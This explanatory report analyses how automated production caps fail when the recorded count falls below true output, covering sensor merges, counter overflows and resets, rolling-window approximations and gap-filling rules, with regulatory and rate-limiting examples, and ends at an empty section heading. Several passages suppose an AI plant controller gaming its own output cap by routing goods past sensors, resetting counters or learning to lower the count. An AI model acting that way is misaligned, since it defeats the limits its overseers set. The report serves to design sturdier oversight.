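# Production Counters and Sensors: How Output Caps Fail When the Count Is Wrong

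## What a production cap counts, and how a wrong count defeats it

A production cap limits how many units, or how much material, a plant may produce in a stated period. Such caps already exist in law. Under US air-pollution rules, a factory's "potential to emit" (roughly, the most it could release at full capacity within its enforceable restrictions) helps determine how strict a review it faces before construction, and a company can lower it by accepting limits on how the factory operates. According to guidance from the US Environmental Protection Agency, Judge Alfred Arraj held in the Louisiana-Pacific rulings of 1987 and 1988 that limits on operating hours, or on the amount of material a plant burns or produces, count towards the calculation, but a blanket limit on emissions does not. Some caps directly limit the number of goods produced. Daily Kanban (2016), a car-industry blog, quoted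 a permit condition that limited Tesla to 25 vehicles an hour across two paint shops during start-up, which comes to at most 219,000 a year.

In a highly automated plant, software can enforce the cap by keeping a running count and stopping the line when the count reaches the limit. But the count is a recorded number, and it can differ from the quantity of goods the plant has actually made. If the count is too low, the plant makes more than the limit allows while every screen shows compliance.

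### The parts of a cap

A working cap has five parts: a measurement point, a counter, an accounting window, a comparison with the limit and a stop action.

The measurement point is the place on the line where a sensor detects or weighs units, and its position determines what the count means. ManualsLib's *Counter Functions Group*, part of the manual for a machine that inspects filled containers, defines "total throughput" as the number of containers that passed the trigger beam, which excludes containers that leave the line before the beam. Sometimes the output figure is actually a count of input. Infor's *In count only*, documentation for a factory-software package, allows one counter to serve as both the in count and the out count if the process cannot lose material and staff account for all scrap.

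The counter turns the sensor's signals into a stored number, which usually passes through more software before it becomes the official total. PackOS's *Counting Production* describes a system that ignores a machine's counter reading if it is lower than or equal to the previous one, is not a number, or is the first the system has received. These rules keep nonsense out of the total, but they also determine which physical events are counted.

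The accounting window is the period over which the cap adds up production. Infor's *Production Counting* describes timestamped counts, entered by hand or automatically, that the software can sum over any period. Regulators have had to consider which period to use, and an index of guidance at the EPA lists a 1987 memo on averaging times for production limits and a 1992 memo on long-term rolling averages. A rolling window always covers the most recent stretch of time, such as the last seven days, so the allowance doesn't reset on a fixed day.

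Of the five parts, the comparison with the limit is the easiest to get right. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested a cap on the number of attempts that a software agent may make at a task. With the cap set at ten, the share of the allowance that a run used rose in step with the workload until it reached exactly 1.0, and stayed there. The program halted without making an eleventh attempt. The test covered only what the paper calls "the controller's arithmetic". A program's attempts happen inside the program, so its counter can hardly miss one, but a sensor has to register a physical product before the program can count it.

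The stop action comes last, and might close a feed valve or halt a conveyor. In *Plantwide Control*, an encyclopedia chapter on organising the control of a whole chemical plant, Skogestad (2011) calls the setting that fixes the production rate the "throughput manipulator", or "gas pedal". A cap has to be able to control that setting. Some plants with parallel units have more than one, and a cap that acts on only one of them leaves the other units running.

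### The recorded count and the true count

The true count, N, is the number of units the plant makes in the window, and the recorded count, C, is the number the cap logic reads. Control engineers make this distinction in their models. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of faults in computer-controlled physical systems, writes the state of the plant as x and the measurement as y = h(x, v), where v is disturbance to the measurement. The controller has no direct access to x and works from an estimate based on y. Bulusu also distinguishes a fault (a deviation in a signal) from an error (a resulting deviation in the estimated state) and a failure (an error that violates a safety-critical or mission-critical requirement). For a cap, a sensor beam that misses units is a fault, a C below N is an error, and output above the limit is a failure.

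No physical law forces a counter's reading to match the number of units produced. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which designs a metering system for computing power, points out in its discussion of billing that physical laws limit how much a machine can deliver but not how much it can report. Similarly, a production line has a top speed, but its counter can show any number.

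Let L be the limit and u the undercount, meaning the share of true output that is missing from the recorded count. Then

C = (1 − u) N

The stop action comes when C reaches L. By then the true count has reached

N = L / (1 − u)

unless the line runs out of capacity first. If the counter misses more units on some days than on others, u is the average over the whole window, weighted by output.

An example plant is capped at 7,000 units in any seven days. Its line can make 1,500 units a day, or 10,500 a week. Each unit takes 2.00 kg of feedstock and 5 kWh of electricity, and the packing station puts 50 units in a carton. If the plant has made nothing in the previous seven days and runs at full speed with a correct counter, it reaches the cap after four days and sixteen hours. If the counter misses 3% of units, the plant can make 7,000/0.97, or about 7,216 units, before the count reaches 7,000.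 That is about 216 units over the cap each week, or about 11,000 a year.

| State of the counter | Recorded count in seven days | True count | Feedstock | Electricity | Full cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% overcount | 7,000 | 6,796 | 13,592 kg | 33,980 kWh | 135 |
| Correct | 7,000 | 7,000 | 14,000 kg | 35,000 kWh | 140 |
| 3% undercount | 7,000 | 7,216 | 14,432 kg | 36,080 kWh | 144 |
| Frozen | falls to 0 | 10,500 | 21,000 kg | 52,500 kWh | 210 |

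A frozen counter adds nothing to the record, so C falls to zero as older entries drop out of the seven-day window, and the plant appears to have its whole allowance left. A partial undercount can also defeat the cap. At an undercount of one third, the formula gives 10,500 units, the most the line can make in a week, so the cap has no effect if the error is any larger. Larger errors are familiar enough that a vendor has written instructions for them. Factbird's *Troubleshooting*, a support page for production-monitoring equipment, lists as an example symptom a system that records 1,000 of 6,000 units. With that fault, the example plant could run at full capacity all week and record only 1,750 units, a quarter of the limit.

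### Overcounts stop the line and undercounts do not

Suppose the counter in the example plant reads 3% high. The line stops at 6,796 units, about 200 short of what the plant may make. Orders go out late, somebody asks why, and a check of the warehouse reveals the error. If the counter reads 3% low instead, the line runs past the cap, but the orders go out and the record ends the week at exactly 7,000, so nobody has a reason to check.

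This asymmetry follows from the way a cap works, and it affects which errors one should expect to find. If overcounts and undercounts began equally often, but staff repaired an overcount within a week while an undercount lasted until a yearly calibration, undercounts would outnumber overcounts by about fifty to one at any given moment. These durations are invented, but undercounts would be more common as long as they lasted longer than overcounts.

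Undercounts are probably harder to catch under a production cap than experience from factories without one suggests. Factbird publishes a guide to fixing low counts, so its users evidently notice them. Those users want the full number, because in an ordinary factory a low count makes the shift look unproductive and muddles the stock figures, and managers complain. Under a cap that binds, a low count lets the plant sell more.

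A faulty production counter also shows few of the usual signs of a bad sensor. Bulusu writes that slow bias in a sensor may go unnoticed "until controllers saturate or exhibit unstable oscillations". A count used only to check a weekly threshold doesn't control equipment from second to second, so bias in it produces neither symptom.

### How a count comes to run low

Most of the ways a cap's output count can go wrong come from five causes. Drift is a slow change in a sensor's error, such as when dust builds up on a lens and the beam misses a few more units each month. A stuck-at fault freezes the sensor's reading at one value, whatever happens in the plant.

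Resets and overflows affect the stored number rather than the sensor. A reset returns the counter to zero after a restart, a power loss or a command. An overflow wraps it to a low or negative value once it passes the largest number it can store. The counters described in the container-inspection manual return to zero at 99,999,999, and resetting them by hand loses the current count unless someone has written it down.

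Units made during a gap in the accounting window are not included in any total. The gap may be two hours with no entries in the record, or the time between the end of one period and the start of the next.

The fifth cause is a measurement point that the controller can avoid or influence. The controller might send goods down a lane with no sensor, or run units so close together that two break the sensor's beam only once. A schedule that favours the lane without a sensor by chance causes the same undercount as one designed to exploit it.

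### Fewer people on the floor, and a controller at the limit

Human-run plants have all of these faults too, but autonomy changes how likely someone is to notice an error and how much excess output it causes.

*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, on "dark factories" that run with almost nobody inside, describes a machine-tool plant in Shenyang where one worker used to tend one or two machines and load and unload them by hand. Someone who lifts every workpiece has a rough idea of how many there were. At a mining company's dark factory in the same article, staff run the whole process from a control centre two kilometres away. They learn about output mainly from instruments, and if the cap uses the same instruments, they can't independently check its count.

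The other change is that the plant runs closer to its limit. If managers make 6,000 units a week because that is all they can sell, a 3% undercount records 5,820 and output stays under the cap. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) defines an "active constraint" as one that the plant should hold at its limiting value for the best economic result. Skogestad's earlier chapter explains that when products sell for enough more than their inputs cost, the best policy is to maximise throughput, so production rises until it reaches a bottleneck. If the cap is below the line's capacity, a controller that maximises output runs the line until the count reaches C = 7,000 every week, and every unit the counter misses is a unit over the cap.

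The standard engineering remedy is to aim below the limit. Skogestad gives the example of a driver who sets the cruise control to 75 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit, in case the speed reading is off. He calls the 5 km/h difference "backoff" and says it has to cover the measurement bias. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) recommends such a margin for an antibody production process, on the grounds that unmeasured disturbances and an imperfect model otherwise make violations inevitable. To protect against a 3% undercount, the example plant would have to stop at a recorded count of 6,790.

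The margin costs money. In Skogestad's formula, the loss equals the backoff multiplied by the value of relaxing the constraint by one unit. If the counter turns out to be correct, the example plant gives up 210 units a week unnecessarily, so there is steady economic pressure to shrink the margin. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* therefore looks for the control structure that minimises this loss. The margin also covers only errors of the size its designer expected, and 210 units would not protect against a frozen counter. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) reaches a related theoretical result, that an optimiser can lose its mathematical guarantee of respecting a constraint when the measured value of that constraint is inaccurate.

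A wrong count can defeat a production cap even when the AI cannot override the cap. *AI Autonomous Governance Factory*, Wei's conceptual proposal for a factory under AI control, places safety rules in a "hard constraint layer" that the AI's reasoning cannot override. Wei's sample rule forbids further heating once the measured temperature of an oven zone passes a threshold. The layer usefully protects the rule from the AI, but if the thermometer reads low, the oven can overheat without triggering the rule. A production cap built the same way would fail if its counter read low. A controller that learns to lower the count itself is a further problem.

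### Where the evidence comes from

Hardly any of the evidence on these failures comes from AI-run factories, because hardly any exist. Wei argues that they are coming but concedes that manufacturing is still a long way from true autonomous operation. The proposal draws on laboratory tests of large AI models, without the sudden lighting changes and irregular incoming material of a real shop floor. Fakti.bg's *До пет години ще се появи първата автомобилна фабрика без хора* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, cites analysts at Gartner and Warburg Research who expect the first car plants without workers around 2030. Partly automated plants are already common. The Xinhua article puts AI use among China's larger manufacturers above 30%, but that figure includes uses unrelated to setting output, such as spotting open flames and saving electricity.

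Most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Theory can establish what a second, independent measurement could detect. Laboratory and simulation studies introduce known faults into sensors, meters and camera-based counters and record what happens. Accident investigations reconstruct how a wrong reading went unchallenged. Several industries already operate under metered limits, including fishing fleets with catch quotas and factories where the government installs its own counters on the production line.

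The formula N = L/(1 − u) also applies to an AI-run plant, since it holds wherever a limit acts on a count. Failure rates are much less transferable because they depend on the sensor, the product and the upkeep. Incentives matter as much as hardware, so a capped plant with an output-maximising controller resembles a fishing vessel or factory that gains from a low count more closely than it resembles a laboratory rig where nobody gains from one.

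## Counter overflows, resets and missed pulses

In most automated plants, the sensor's signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer wired to the line's sensors and motors. The PLC filters the signal, reads it at intervals and adds one to a stored number for each unit it detects. A unit can be missed at any of these steps. Manufacturers' manuals explain well how this happens, but not how often it happens in real plants.

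### Short gaps and touching units

A PLC repeats a cycle called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs. It can miss a signal that begins and ends between two readings. An input filter that suppresses electrical noise also removes very short signals. For one family of PLCs, Mitsubishi Electric's *Receiving short pulses* (2019) states that both the on and off periods of a signal must each be longer than the 10 ms filter time plus one scan.

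The off time is there because of how a PLC recognises a new unit. IEC (2003), the international standards body for electrical engineering, defines the usual method in two lines of its PLC programming standard, IEC 61131-3:

Q := CLK AND NOT M
M := CLK

CLK is the present reading of the sensor, M is the previous reading, and Q is the signal that adds one to the count. The count goes up only if the beam is blocked now and was clear at the last reading. If two units pass without a clear reading between them, they count as one.

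Suppose a scan in the example plant takes 20 ms, so the beam has to stay clear for more than 30 ms between units. Units 200 mm long on a belt moving at 0.5 m/s block the beam for 400 ms each, which is long enough to detect. But the belt travels only 15 mm in 30 ms, so the PLC may count two units as one if the gap between them is smaller than that, and it always will if they touch. At the plant's average rate of 1,500 units a day, evenly spaced units would arrive 58 seconds apart, but units can bunch up, for instance behind a jam, and the undercount depends on how often they do. If 6% of units travel in touching pairs, the undercount is 3%.

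The usual remedy for short pulses is a high-speed counter, a separate circuit that counts pulses without waiting for the scan. Siemens' *Application examples for High-Speed Counters (HSC)* (2016) recommends them because the main program cycle cannot detect many fast events. A high-speed counter could register a 10 mm gap that the ordinary program misses, but it can't separate touching units, because the beam never clears between them and the sensor sends only one pulse. Counting touching units requires a device that spaces them out, or a different measurement such as weight. The extra hardware can also introduce new faults. Rockwell Automation's *Counter Configuration Tab* describes a module with a second input that sets the direction of counting, so if that input sticks in the high state, every unit lowers the count by one.

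### Bounce and double counts

Mechanical switches tend to overcount. When a contact closes or opens, it can bounce for a few milliseconds, and each bounce may register as another unit. According to EEJournal, the engineer Jack Ganssle measured this by pressing 18 kinds of switch 300 times each. His *A Guide to Debouncing* excludes two outliers and reports that the other 16 bounced for about 1.6 ms on average and 6.2 ms at most. One of the outliers, a red pushbutton, once bounced for 157 ms when it opened.

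The standard fix is to ignore a change until the signal has been stable for a set time. An example program in the IEC standard waits 10 ms by default, which would cover all 16 ordinary switches. Covering the bad pushbutton too would require a wait of about 160 ms. With a 20 ms scan added, the belt in the example plant would need 90 mm between units instead of 15 mm, and the PLC would merge many more of them. Under a cap, engineers are more likely to lengthen the wait than to shorten it, because people complain about double counts but not about merged units. Ganssle tested switches on a bench, and an optical sensor has no contacts to bounce, so his figures are better evidence of the trade-off than of the error to expect in a factory.

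A programming mistake can produce far larger overcounts. PLC languages have a ready-made counter called CTU, for "count up", but its behaviour varies. Kollmorgen's *CTU / CTUr* describes a version that adds one every time the program calls it while the input is on, unless the programmer puts an edge detector in front of it. Rockwell Automation's *CTU* describes the same behaviour, but Rockwell Automation's *Count Up (CTU)*, for a different range of the company's controllers, describes a counter that adds one only when the input changes from off to on. In the example plant, a CTU without edge detection would count each unit about 20 times and stop the line after about 350 units, so staff would find the mistake on the first day.

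### How long a counter lasts

The time until a counter reaches the largest number it can store is its range divided by the rate of counting:

t = R / r

A signed 16-bit integer, a common format, goes up to 32,767. If the example plant runs exactly at its cap of 1,000 units a day, it will fill a lifetime counter of this size in about 33 days. A bottling line that fills 60,000 bottles an hour would reach the same limit in about 33 minutes.

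| Storage | Largest value | Time at 1,000 units a day | Time at 60,000 units an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three decimal digits | 999 | 1 day | 1 minute |
| Signed 16-bit | 32,767 | 33 days | 33 minutes |
| Unsigned 16-bit | 65,535 | 66 days | 66 minutes |
| Unsigned 24-bit | 16,777,215 | 46 years | 12 days |
| Signed 32-bit | 2,147,483,647 | 5,880 years | 4 years |

Network engineers ran into this problem as their equipment got faster. The IETF standard *The Interfaces Group MIB* (RFC 2863, 2000) gives the time a busy link takes to fill a 32-bit byte counter. At 10 megabits a second the counter wraps in just over 57 minutes, at 100 megabits in 5.7 minutes, and at one gigabit in 34 seconds. Software that reads the counter less often than it wraps can miss a wrap. A factory has the same problem if it speeds up a line and keeps the old counter.

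The IETF chose 64-bit counters, which would take almost five years to wrap even at a terabit a second. It rejected the simpler option of counting in blocks of 1,024 bytes because light traffic would then seem to arrive in bursts. A plant could also extend its counter's range by counting cartons of 50 instead of units, but up to 49 finished units could then be missing from the count at any time. The old 32-bit counters had to remain available, and they report the lower half of the 64-bit number. Software that reads them still has the overflow problem, so a plant that widens its counter has to check every program that reads it.

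### At the top of the range

When a signed 16-bit counter overflows, it wraps from 32,767 to −32,768. Overflows have caused faults in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, the Boeing 787 and Bitcoin.

Suppose the cap logic calculates weekly output as the lifetime count minus the count seven days earlier. At a steady 1,000 units a day, when the lifetime count should reach 32,768, the older reading is 25,768. The difference should be 7,000, and the line should stop. Instead, the counter wraps to −32,768, the logic calculates −32,768 − 25,768 = −58,536, and the test "count at or above 7,000" is false.

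The test stays false for seven days, until the older reading also dates from after the wrap, during which the line can make 10,500 units. The difference then comes out as 10,500 and the cap stops the line. The overflow does show in the record, but a week late. A programmer can prevent the delay by doing the subtraction in 16 bits too, because the result then wraps by 65,536 and comes out as 7,000.

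A check that looks sensible can make the wrap much worse. Sepasoft's *Setting Up Production Counters*, documentation for factory software, gives sample code that passes on a count only if it is above zero and the signal quality is good. After a signed 16-bit counter wraps, it stays at or below zero for more than 32,000 units. The check would discard all those readings, so at full speed the official total would freeze for about 22 days and the seven-day difference would fall to zero.

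Other counters saturate, or stop at their largest value. The IEC definition of CTU works this way. If the reset input is on, the count becomes zero; otherwise each pulse adds one until the count reaches a maximum chosen by the manufacturer. The output is on when the count is at or above the preset limit. Saturation is safe for a counter that starts from zero each week, as long as the limit is within its range, because a count stuck at the maximum keeps the line stopped. But if the cap uses seven-day differences in a lifetime counter, saturation is unsafe, because the difference falls to zero within a week and does not recover by itself.

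Counters from different manufacturers also stop at different points. Neuron Automation's *CTU block* counts past the limit and stops at 32,767. Beckhoff's *CTU* stops at the limit itself, so if the line fails to stop, the record still shows exactly 7,000. Rockwell Automation's count-up instruction continues past the limit and sets an overflow bit when it passes 2,147,483,647. Rockwell lists no fault specific to the instruction, so the bit is useful only if a program checks it.

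The counters in Siemens' *Ladder Logic (LAD) for S7-300 and S7-400 Programming* (2010) stop at 999. The example plant would reach that count in 16 hours at full speed, and a test for 7,000 would never be true. A programmer can keep a longer total with the addition instruction, which signals an overflow if a 16-bit result exceeds 32,767. According to Siemens, an overflow also turns off the instruction's enable output, and functions that depend on that output don't run. If the comparison with the limit is one of those functions, the overflow disables the cap.

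Wider integers easily solve most of this. The IEC standard includes 64-bit versions of the same counter, which no factory could fill. They don't correct for merged units, however, and a reset makes their count wrong, just as it does with a smaller counter.

### Restarts and reset commands

Some PLC memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Kollmorgen's counter resets to zero each time the application starts. If the example plant's cap reads a counter like this directly, each restart gives the plant its full allowance again. If the PLC restarts every night, the count never exceeds 1,500, so the cap never takes effect.

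Programmers can preserve a counter's value through a power cut by marking it with the IEC standard's RETAIN qualifier, but a cold restart still sets it back to its starting value. Restarts can also add or lose a single unit, a minor error compared with losing the whole total. Under the IEC rules, a unit sitting in the beam during a cold restart produces an extra count. Rockwell Automation's instruction prevents this by suppressing counting on the first scan, so a unit that rolled into the beam while the power was off goes uncounted.

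Reset commands are harder to guard against because ordinary operation needs them. In the IEC counter, the reset takes priority over counting, so the count stays at zero while the reset input is on, no matter how many units pass. In Rockwell Automation's example, a second switch on the line triggers a reset that clears both the total and the status bits. An AI controller that can write to the PLC's memory can do the same, and it might do so without trying to defeat the cap, such as when it clears a jam or starts a new job.

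One remedy for resets is to have the cap read a cumulative count that does not reset, rather than the count for the current job. OPC Foundation's *DataTypes*, part of a common data format for packaging machines, lists both. Sepasoft's documentation describes counters that only its own production module can reset. The machine's program cannot reset these counters, but whoever controls the production module still can.

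### Rebuilding the total after a reset

Plants can also keep the total outside the PLC, in software that reads the counter at intervals and adds up the increases. Prometheus, a widely used program for monitoring computer systems, does this with counters that restart often. *How Exactly Does PromQL Calculate Rates?* (Volz, 2021) explains that if a reading is lower than the previous one, Prometheus assumes the counter reset to zero and adds the new reading to the total.

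Suppose the last reading was 5,000. The line makes 40 more units, the counter resets, and the line makes another 25 before the next reading. Prometheus would calculate a total of 5,025, but the true count is 5,065. Volz warns that increments between the last reading and the reset are permanently lost. In the example plant, readings every 15 seconds would usually lose one unit at most. Daily readings could lose up to 1,500, and the software could also miss the reset. If the counter reads 300, resets immediately afterwards and climbs to 1,500 by the next day, the software detects no fall and records an increase of 1,200 instead of 1,500.

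For this reason, Robust Perception's *existential issues with metrics* advises against this kind of monitoring when individual increments matter, and recommends logging each event instead. An event log would suit an output cap better, but it would still omit any unit that the sensor or the PLC missed.

A lower reading may also mean that the counter wrapped. AVEVA's *Scenario 2* (2021), a guide to software that stores production data, gives the example of a counter that reads 123 and then 3. The software records 3 new units if the user has set it up for a counter that resets, and 80 if the user has set it up for one that wraps at 200. With the wrong setting, the count is 77 units too low if the counter actually wrapped, or 77 too high if it actually reset.

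When a count drops, assuming a wrap is safer for a cap because a mistake then causes an overcount. Infor's *Example for counter OPC items* uses that setting with a range of one million, so a real reset at 5,000 could add about 995,000 units that nobody made. The same example specifies an acceptable rate of change, which could catch such a jump, but if the software just discards the jump, it also loses any real units made in that interval. Prometheus can also overcount. In *Counter value decreases even though the target did not restart*, the user ashishvaishno reported that a counter at 7,756,564 dipped by one without a restart, and the calculated rate shot up.

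Software needn't guess whether a counter has reset if the machine logs its own resets. The IETF standard provides a field for the time of the last break in a counter. If that time has changed between two readings, monitoring software should discard the difference between them. This leaves a harmless gap in a traffic chart, but it omits the units made in that interval from a production total. A cap could instead count the interval as if the line had run at top speed, which in the example plant uses about 63 units of allowance for each hour between readings. Both methods depend on the machine whose counter reset to log the reset accurately. The IETF cites a survey in which many network devices and monitoring programs did not correctly follow the earlier rules for breaks in a counter, because their makers found those rules too burdensome.

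## Accounting windows and gaps in the record

A plant can exceed its cap even if its counter never resets and registers every unit while it is on. The software may leave out units made in the last seven days, or use too low a figure for hours when the counter was off.

### Fixed weeks

The simplest cap resets its total to zero at a fixed time, such as midnight at the start of each Monday. A plant can then make a full allowance at the end of one week and another at the start of the next, or up to 2L units in a period as long as one window. The line in the example plant is too slow to make 2L units in seven days, but it can run for nine days and eight hours across the boundary and make 14,000 units. Of these, 10,500 fall within a single seven-day period, 50% more than the cap, although the record for each week shows exactly 7,000.

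To produce this burst, the plant has to stand idle at the start of the first week and the end of the second, so its long-run average is still 7,000 a week. The excess from an undercount, by contrast, keeps building up. The burst hardly affects a cap meant to limit yearly sales, but it could defeat one meant to limit how much of a hazardous product leaves the plant in any seven-day period.

### Rolling windows and their approximations

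An exact rolling window needs a log with the time of every unit. Before each new unit, the software counts the entries from the last seven days. The example plant would have to store at most 7,000 timestamps, which an ordinary computer can easily do. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, faced a much larger task when it built a system to limit how many requests each visitor could send. Desgats explains in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* that exact logs would have taken too much memory and processing.

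Some methods use less storage by keeping totals instead of times. A bucketed window might keep one total per day and add today's to those of the previous six days. At noon it covers only six and a half days, so anything the plant made in the afternoon seven days ago has already dropped out. The plant can therefore exceed the cap by at most half of what the line can make in one bucket, or 750 units with daily buckets and 31 with hourly ones. Adding one more bucket prevents this by making the window slightly too long. With hourly buckets, the plant would then make about 41 fewer units a week.

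Cloudflare chose a method that needs only two totals:

estimate = A(1 − f) + B

A is the output of the previous fixed window, B is the output so far in the current one, and f is the fraction of the current window that has passed. In Desgats's example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A visitor sent 42 requests in the previous minute and 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current one, so the estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, just under the limit.

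The estimate is exact if the previous window's output was evenly spread. Suppose instead that the example plant starts up at noon on a Thursday after a long shutdown and makes 5,250 units by midnight on Sunday. By noon the next Thursday, the formula counts only half of those units, so the plant could have made another 4,375, for a total of 9,625 in seven days. A controller that runs the line whenever the cap allows would produce this result without anyone planning it.

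| Method | What the software stores | Most the example plant can make in any seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed week | 1 total | 10,500 |
| Weighted two-window estimate | 2 totals | 9,625 |
| Daily buckets | 7 totals | 7,750 |
| Hourly buckets | 168 totals | 7,031 |
| Exact log | up to 7,000 times | 7,000 |

The weighted estimate looks much better than this in Cloudflare's own measurements. In an analysis of 400 million requests from 270,000 sources, the system wrongly allowed or blocked 0.003% of requests, and the estimated rate differed from the real one by 6% on average. Three sources got through while above their limit, all by less than 15%, and the system blocked none that were below it. But most visitors to a website probably never come near the limit, so errors in their estimates have no effect, whereas a plant that produces up to its cap reaches the limit every week. Mistakes also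 do less harm on the web, because *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) recommends such limits for requests that users can delay or retry. A plant can't take back a unit it has already made and sold.

Another common method, the leaky bucket, adds one to a total for each unit and drains the total at the permitted rate. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free security certificates for websites and limits how many each registered domain can get per week, switched to an algorithm of this kind. The method's accuracy depends on the size of the bucket. If the example plant's bucket held 7,000 units and drained by 1,000 a day, a line at full speed would add a net 500 a day, so it could run for 14 days and make 21,000 units before the cap stopped it. With a bucket of 500, the line could make at most 7,500 units in seven days.

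### Late records, clock changes and parallel lines

Even an exact log fails if its entries arrive late. For every hour that the record lags behind the line, the example plant can make about 63 more units before the cap stops it, and a day-long network failure would allow 1,500. Late entries must also show when the units were made. If the software dates them by arrival instead, the total is too low until they arrive and then, a week later, too high. If the software has already closed the week's accounts, it may leave them out. The safest rule is to stop the line whenever the latest record is more than a few minutes old.

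A rolling window also depends on the clock. If someone sets the clock forward by a day, a day's entries expire early and the plant gains up to 1,500 units of allowance. A jump of seven days empties the window. Daylight saving time can cause a smaller error each autumn, when one hour occurs twice. Software that files its totals under the local hour may overwrite the first hour's total with the second's and lose about 63 units. Using universal time, which has no seasonal changes, avoids the daylight saving error.

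Lines that share a cap can exceed it if each checks the total before the others have updated it. Suppose the example plant has a cap of 7,000 units, a shared total of 6,600, and three lines that work in batches of 400. Each line reads 6,600, has room for one batch and starts it, so the plant ends up with 7,800 units. To prevent this, each line should reserve its batch by adding 400 to the total in one indivisible step, and start only if the result is no higher than 7,000.

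Cloudflare's servers also add to their shared totals in indivisible steps, but Desgats explains that they do so in the background so that visitors don't have to wait. A visitor can therefore exceed the limit until the servers receive the instruction to block. Each Cloudflare data centre keeps its own count, which works because traffic from one address normally goes to the same centre. A company with two plants under one cap couldn't copy this arrangement, because if each plant compared its own count with the full limit, together they could make twice that amount.

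### Time periods in US air permits

Hunt and Seitz (1989), in *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, told the US EPA's regional offices that a limit on production or operation in an air permit should generally cover no more than a month. A plant with large and unpredictable swings in output could have a limit covering up to a year if the period rolled forward each month. A calendar-year limit was never acceptable. A limit of 666 operating hours a month could therefore help a boiler avoid the stricter review for major polluters, but a limit of 8,000 hours a year would not.

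The reason Hunt and Seitz give in the memo is that, with a monthly limit, the agency doesn't have to wait most of a year to establish a violation. They don't discuss the double allowance at the turn of the year, which a rolling limit also largely prevents.

Ease of checking also helps explain why the Louisiana-Pacific ruling favoured production limits over blanket emission limits. The company ran two plants in Colorado that made waferboard, a wood panel. Arraj (1987), in *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific Corp*, reasoned that officials could check limits on hours or materials against purchasing, accounting and production records, whereas compliance with the emission limits would be "virtually impossible to verify or enforce". The policy on time periods came from an EPA memo written seven months before the ruling.

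A rolling limit has its own weakness at the start, when the window is empty. If the example plant had a rolling yearly cap of 365,000 units instead of its weekly one, it could run at full speed for about 243 days before the cap stopped it. In a later EPA memo, *Use of Long Term Rolling Averages to Limit Potential to Emit*, Rasnic (1992) therefore considers it reasonable to require interim limits during the first year. Rasnic also puts the burden on the company to show that it needs a long window. A greeting card printer, for instance, can usually predict its Christmas rush, so the permit could set higher monthly limits for the busy season instead of using a long window.

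Permit writers don't always follow the policy. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) examined 523 limits at 16 natural-gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma and found 25 whose time periods did not fit the guidance. Nine were yearly limits in a single Colorado permit, which the state attributed to a permit writer's error. Another 14 came from Oklahoma permits based on a template that gave limits in tons per year without specifying a rolling year. Only two of the 25 restricted a plant's operation rather than its emissions, so the audit is weak evidence about production caps. According to the report, longer periods mean that a facility or an inspector may not detect a problem until months after it began.

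### Filling gaps in the count

Suppose the example plant's counter fails for two days while the line runs at full speed and makes 3,000 units. If the software enters zero for the gap, the plant can exceed its cap by 3,000 units. Repeating the last reading of a running total has the same effect, because the total doesn't rise. Repeating the last hourly rate is better if the line runs steadily, but if the counter failed during a slow hour of 20 units, the software would record only 960. Entering the line's top speed can't undercount production, but if the line was idle, the plant loses 3,000 units of allowance. That possible loss gives its managers a good reason to repair the counter quickly.

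US rules for power-station chimneys use a graded version of this idea. Under Part 75 of the federal environmental regulations, power stations in emission-trading schemes have to fill every gap in their pollution records. The substitute value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, meaning the percentage of operating hours with valid data. eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, bases availability on 8,760 hours of operation, equal to a full year. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets these values:

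| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
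| Below 80% | Maximum potential concentration | Same |

As EPA (2021) points out, the substitute data count towards compliance, so companies have an incentive to keep their monitors running.

Treating short gaps leniently would be risky for a production cap. Suppose the example plant makes 1,000 units a day while its counter works and 1,500 a day during gaps of up to 24 hours. If the gaps add up to 5% of the year, the counter's availability stays at 95%, and the software fills each gap at 1,000 units a day. The record would then miss about 9,100 units a year, nearly as many as a permanent 3% undercount would. Assuming top-speed production from the first hour of every gap would remove this loophole.

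Evidence from air pollution suggests that people take advantage of unmonitored time. Under the Clean Air Act, some monitors take readings only once every six days, on a known schedule. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared satellite data for monitored and unmonitored days and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the standard. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for monitors that stopped at convenient times. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on pollution-alert days, and a test of more than 1,300 monitors found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. These statistical patterns can't prove intent at any one monitor.

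High Country News' *Judge disciplines L-P* reports that Louisiana-Pacific admitted tampering with the pollution monitor at its Olathe plant and raising production at night, when state regulators were less likely to detect the extra emissions. A judge fined the company $37 million for breaking environmental laws there and for selling a product that fell short of its claims.

Some gaps cannot be filled afterwards, even with full access to the site. In June 2022, Iran removed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had used to monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts. The agency has since reported that it lost continuity of knowledge, meaning an unbroken record, of Iran's centrifuge production. New cameras would record only what Iran makes after they are installed. Inspectors can count the centrifuges they find, but that count is only a minimum, because others may be elsewhere.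 Similarly, a stock check at an ordinary factory after a gap finds the units in the warehouse but not those that have already left.

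## Drift and stuck sensors, and how long a silent fault lasts

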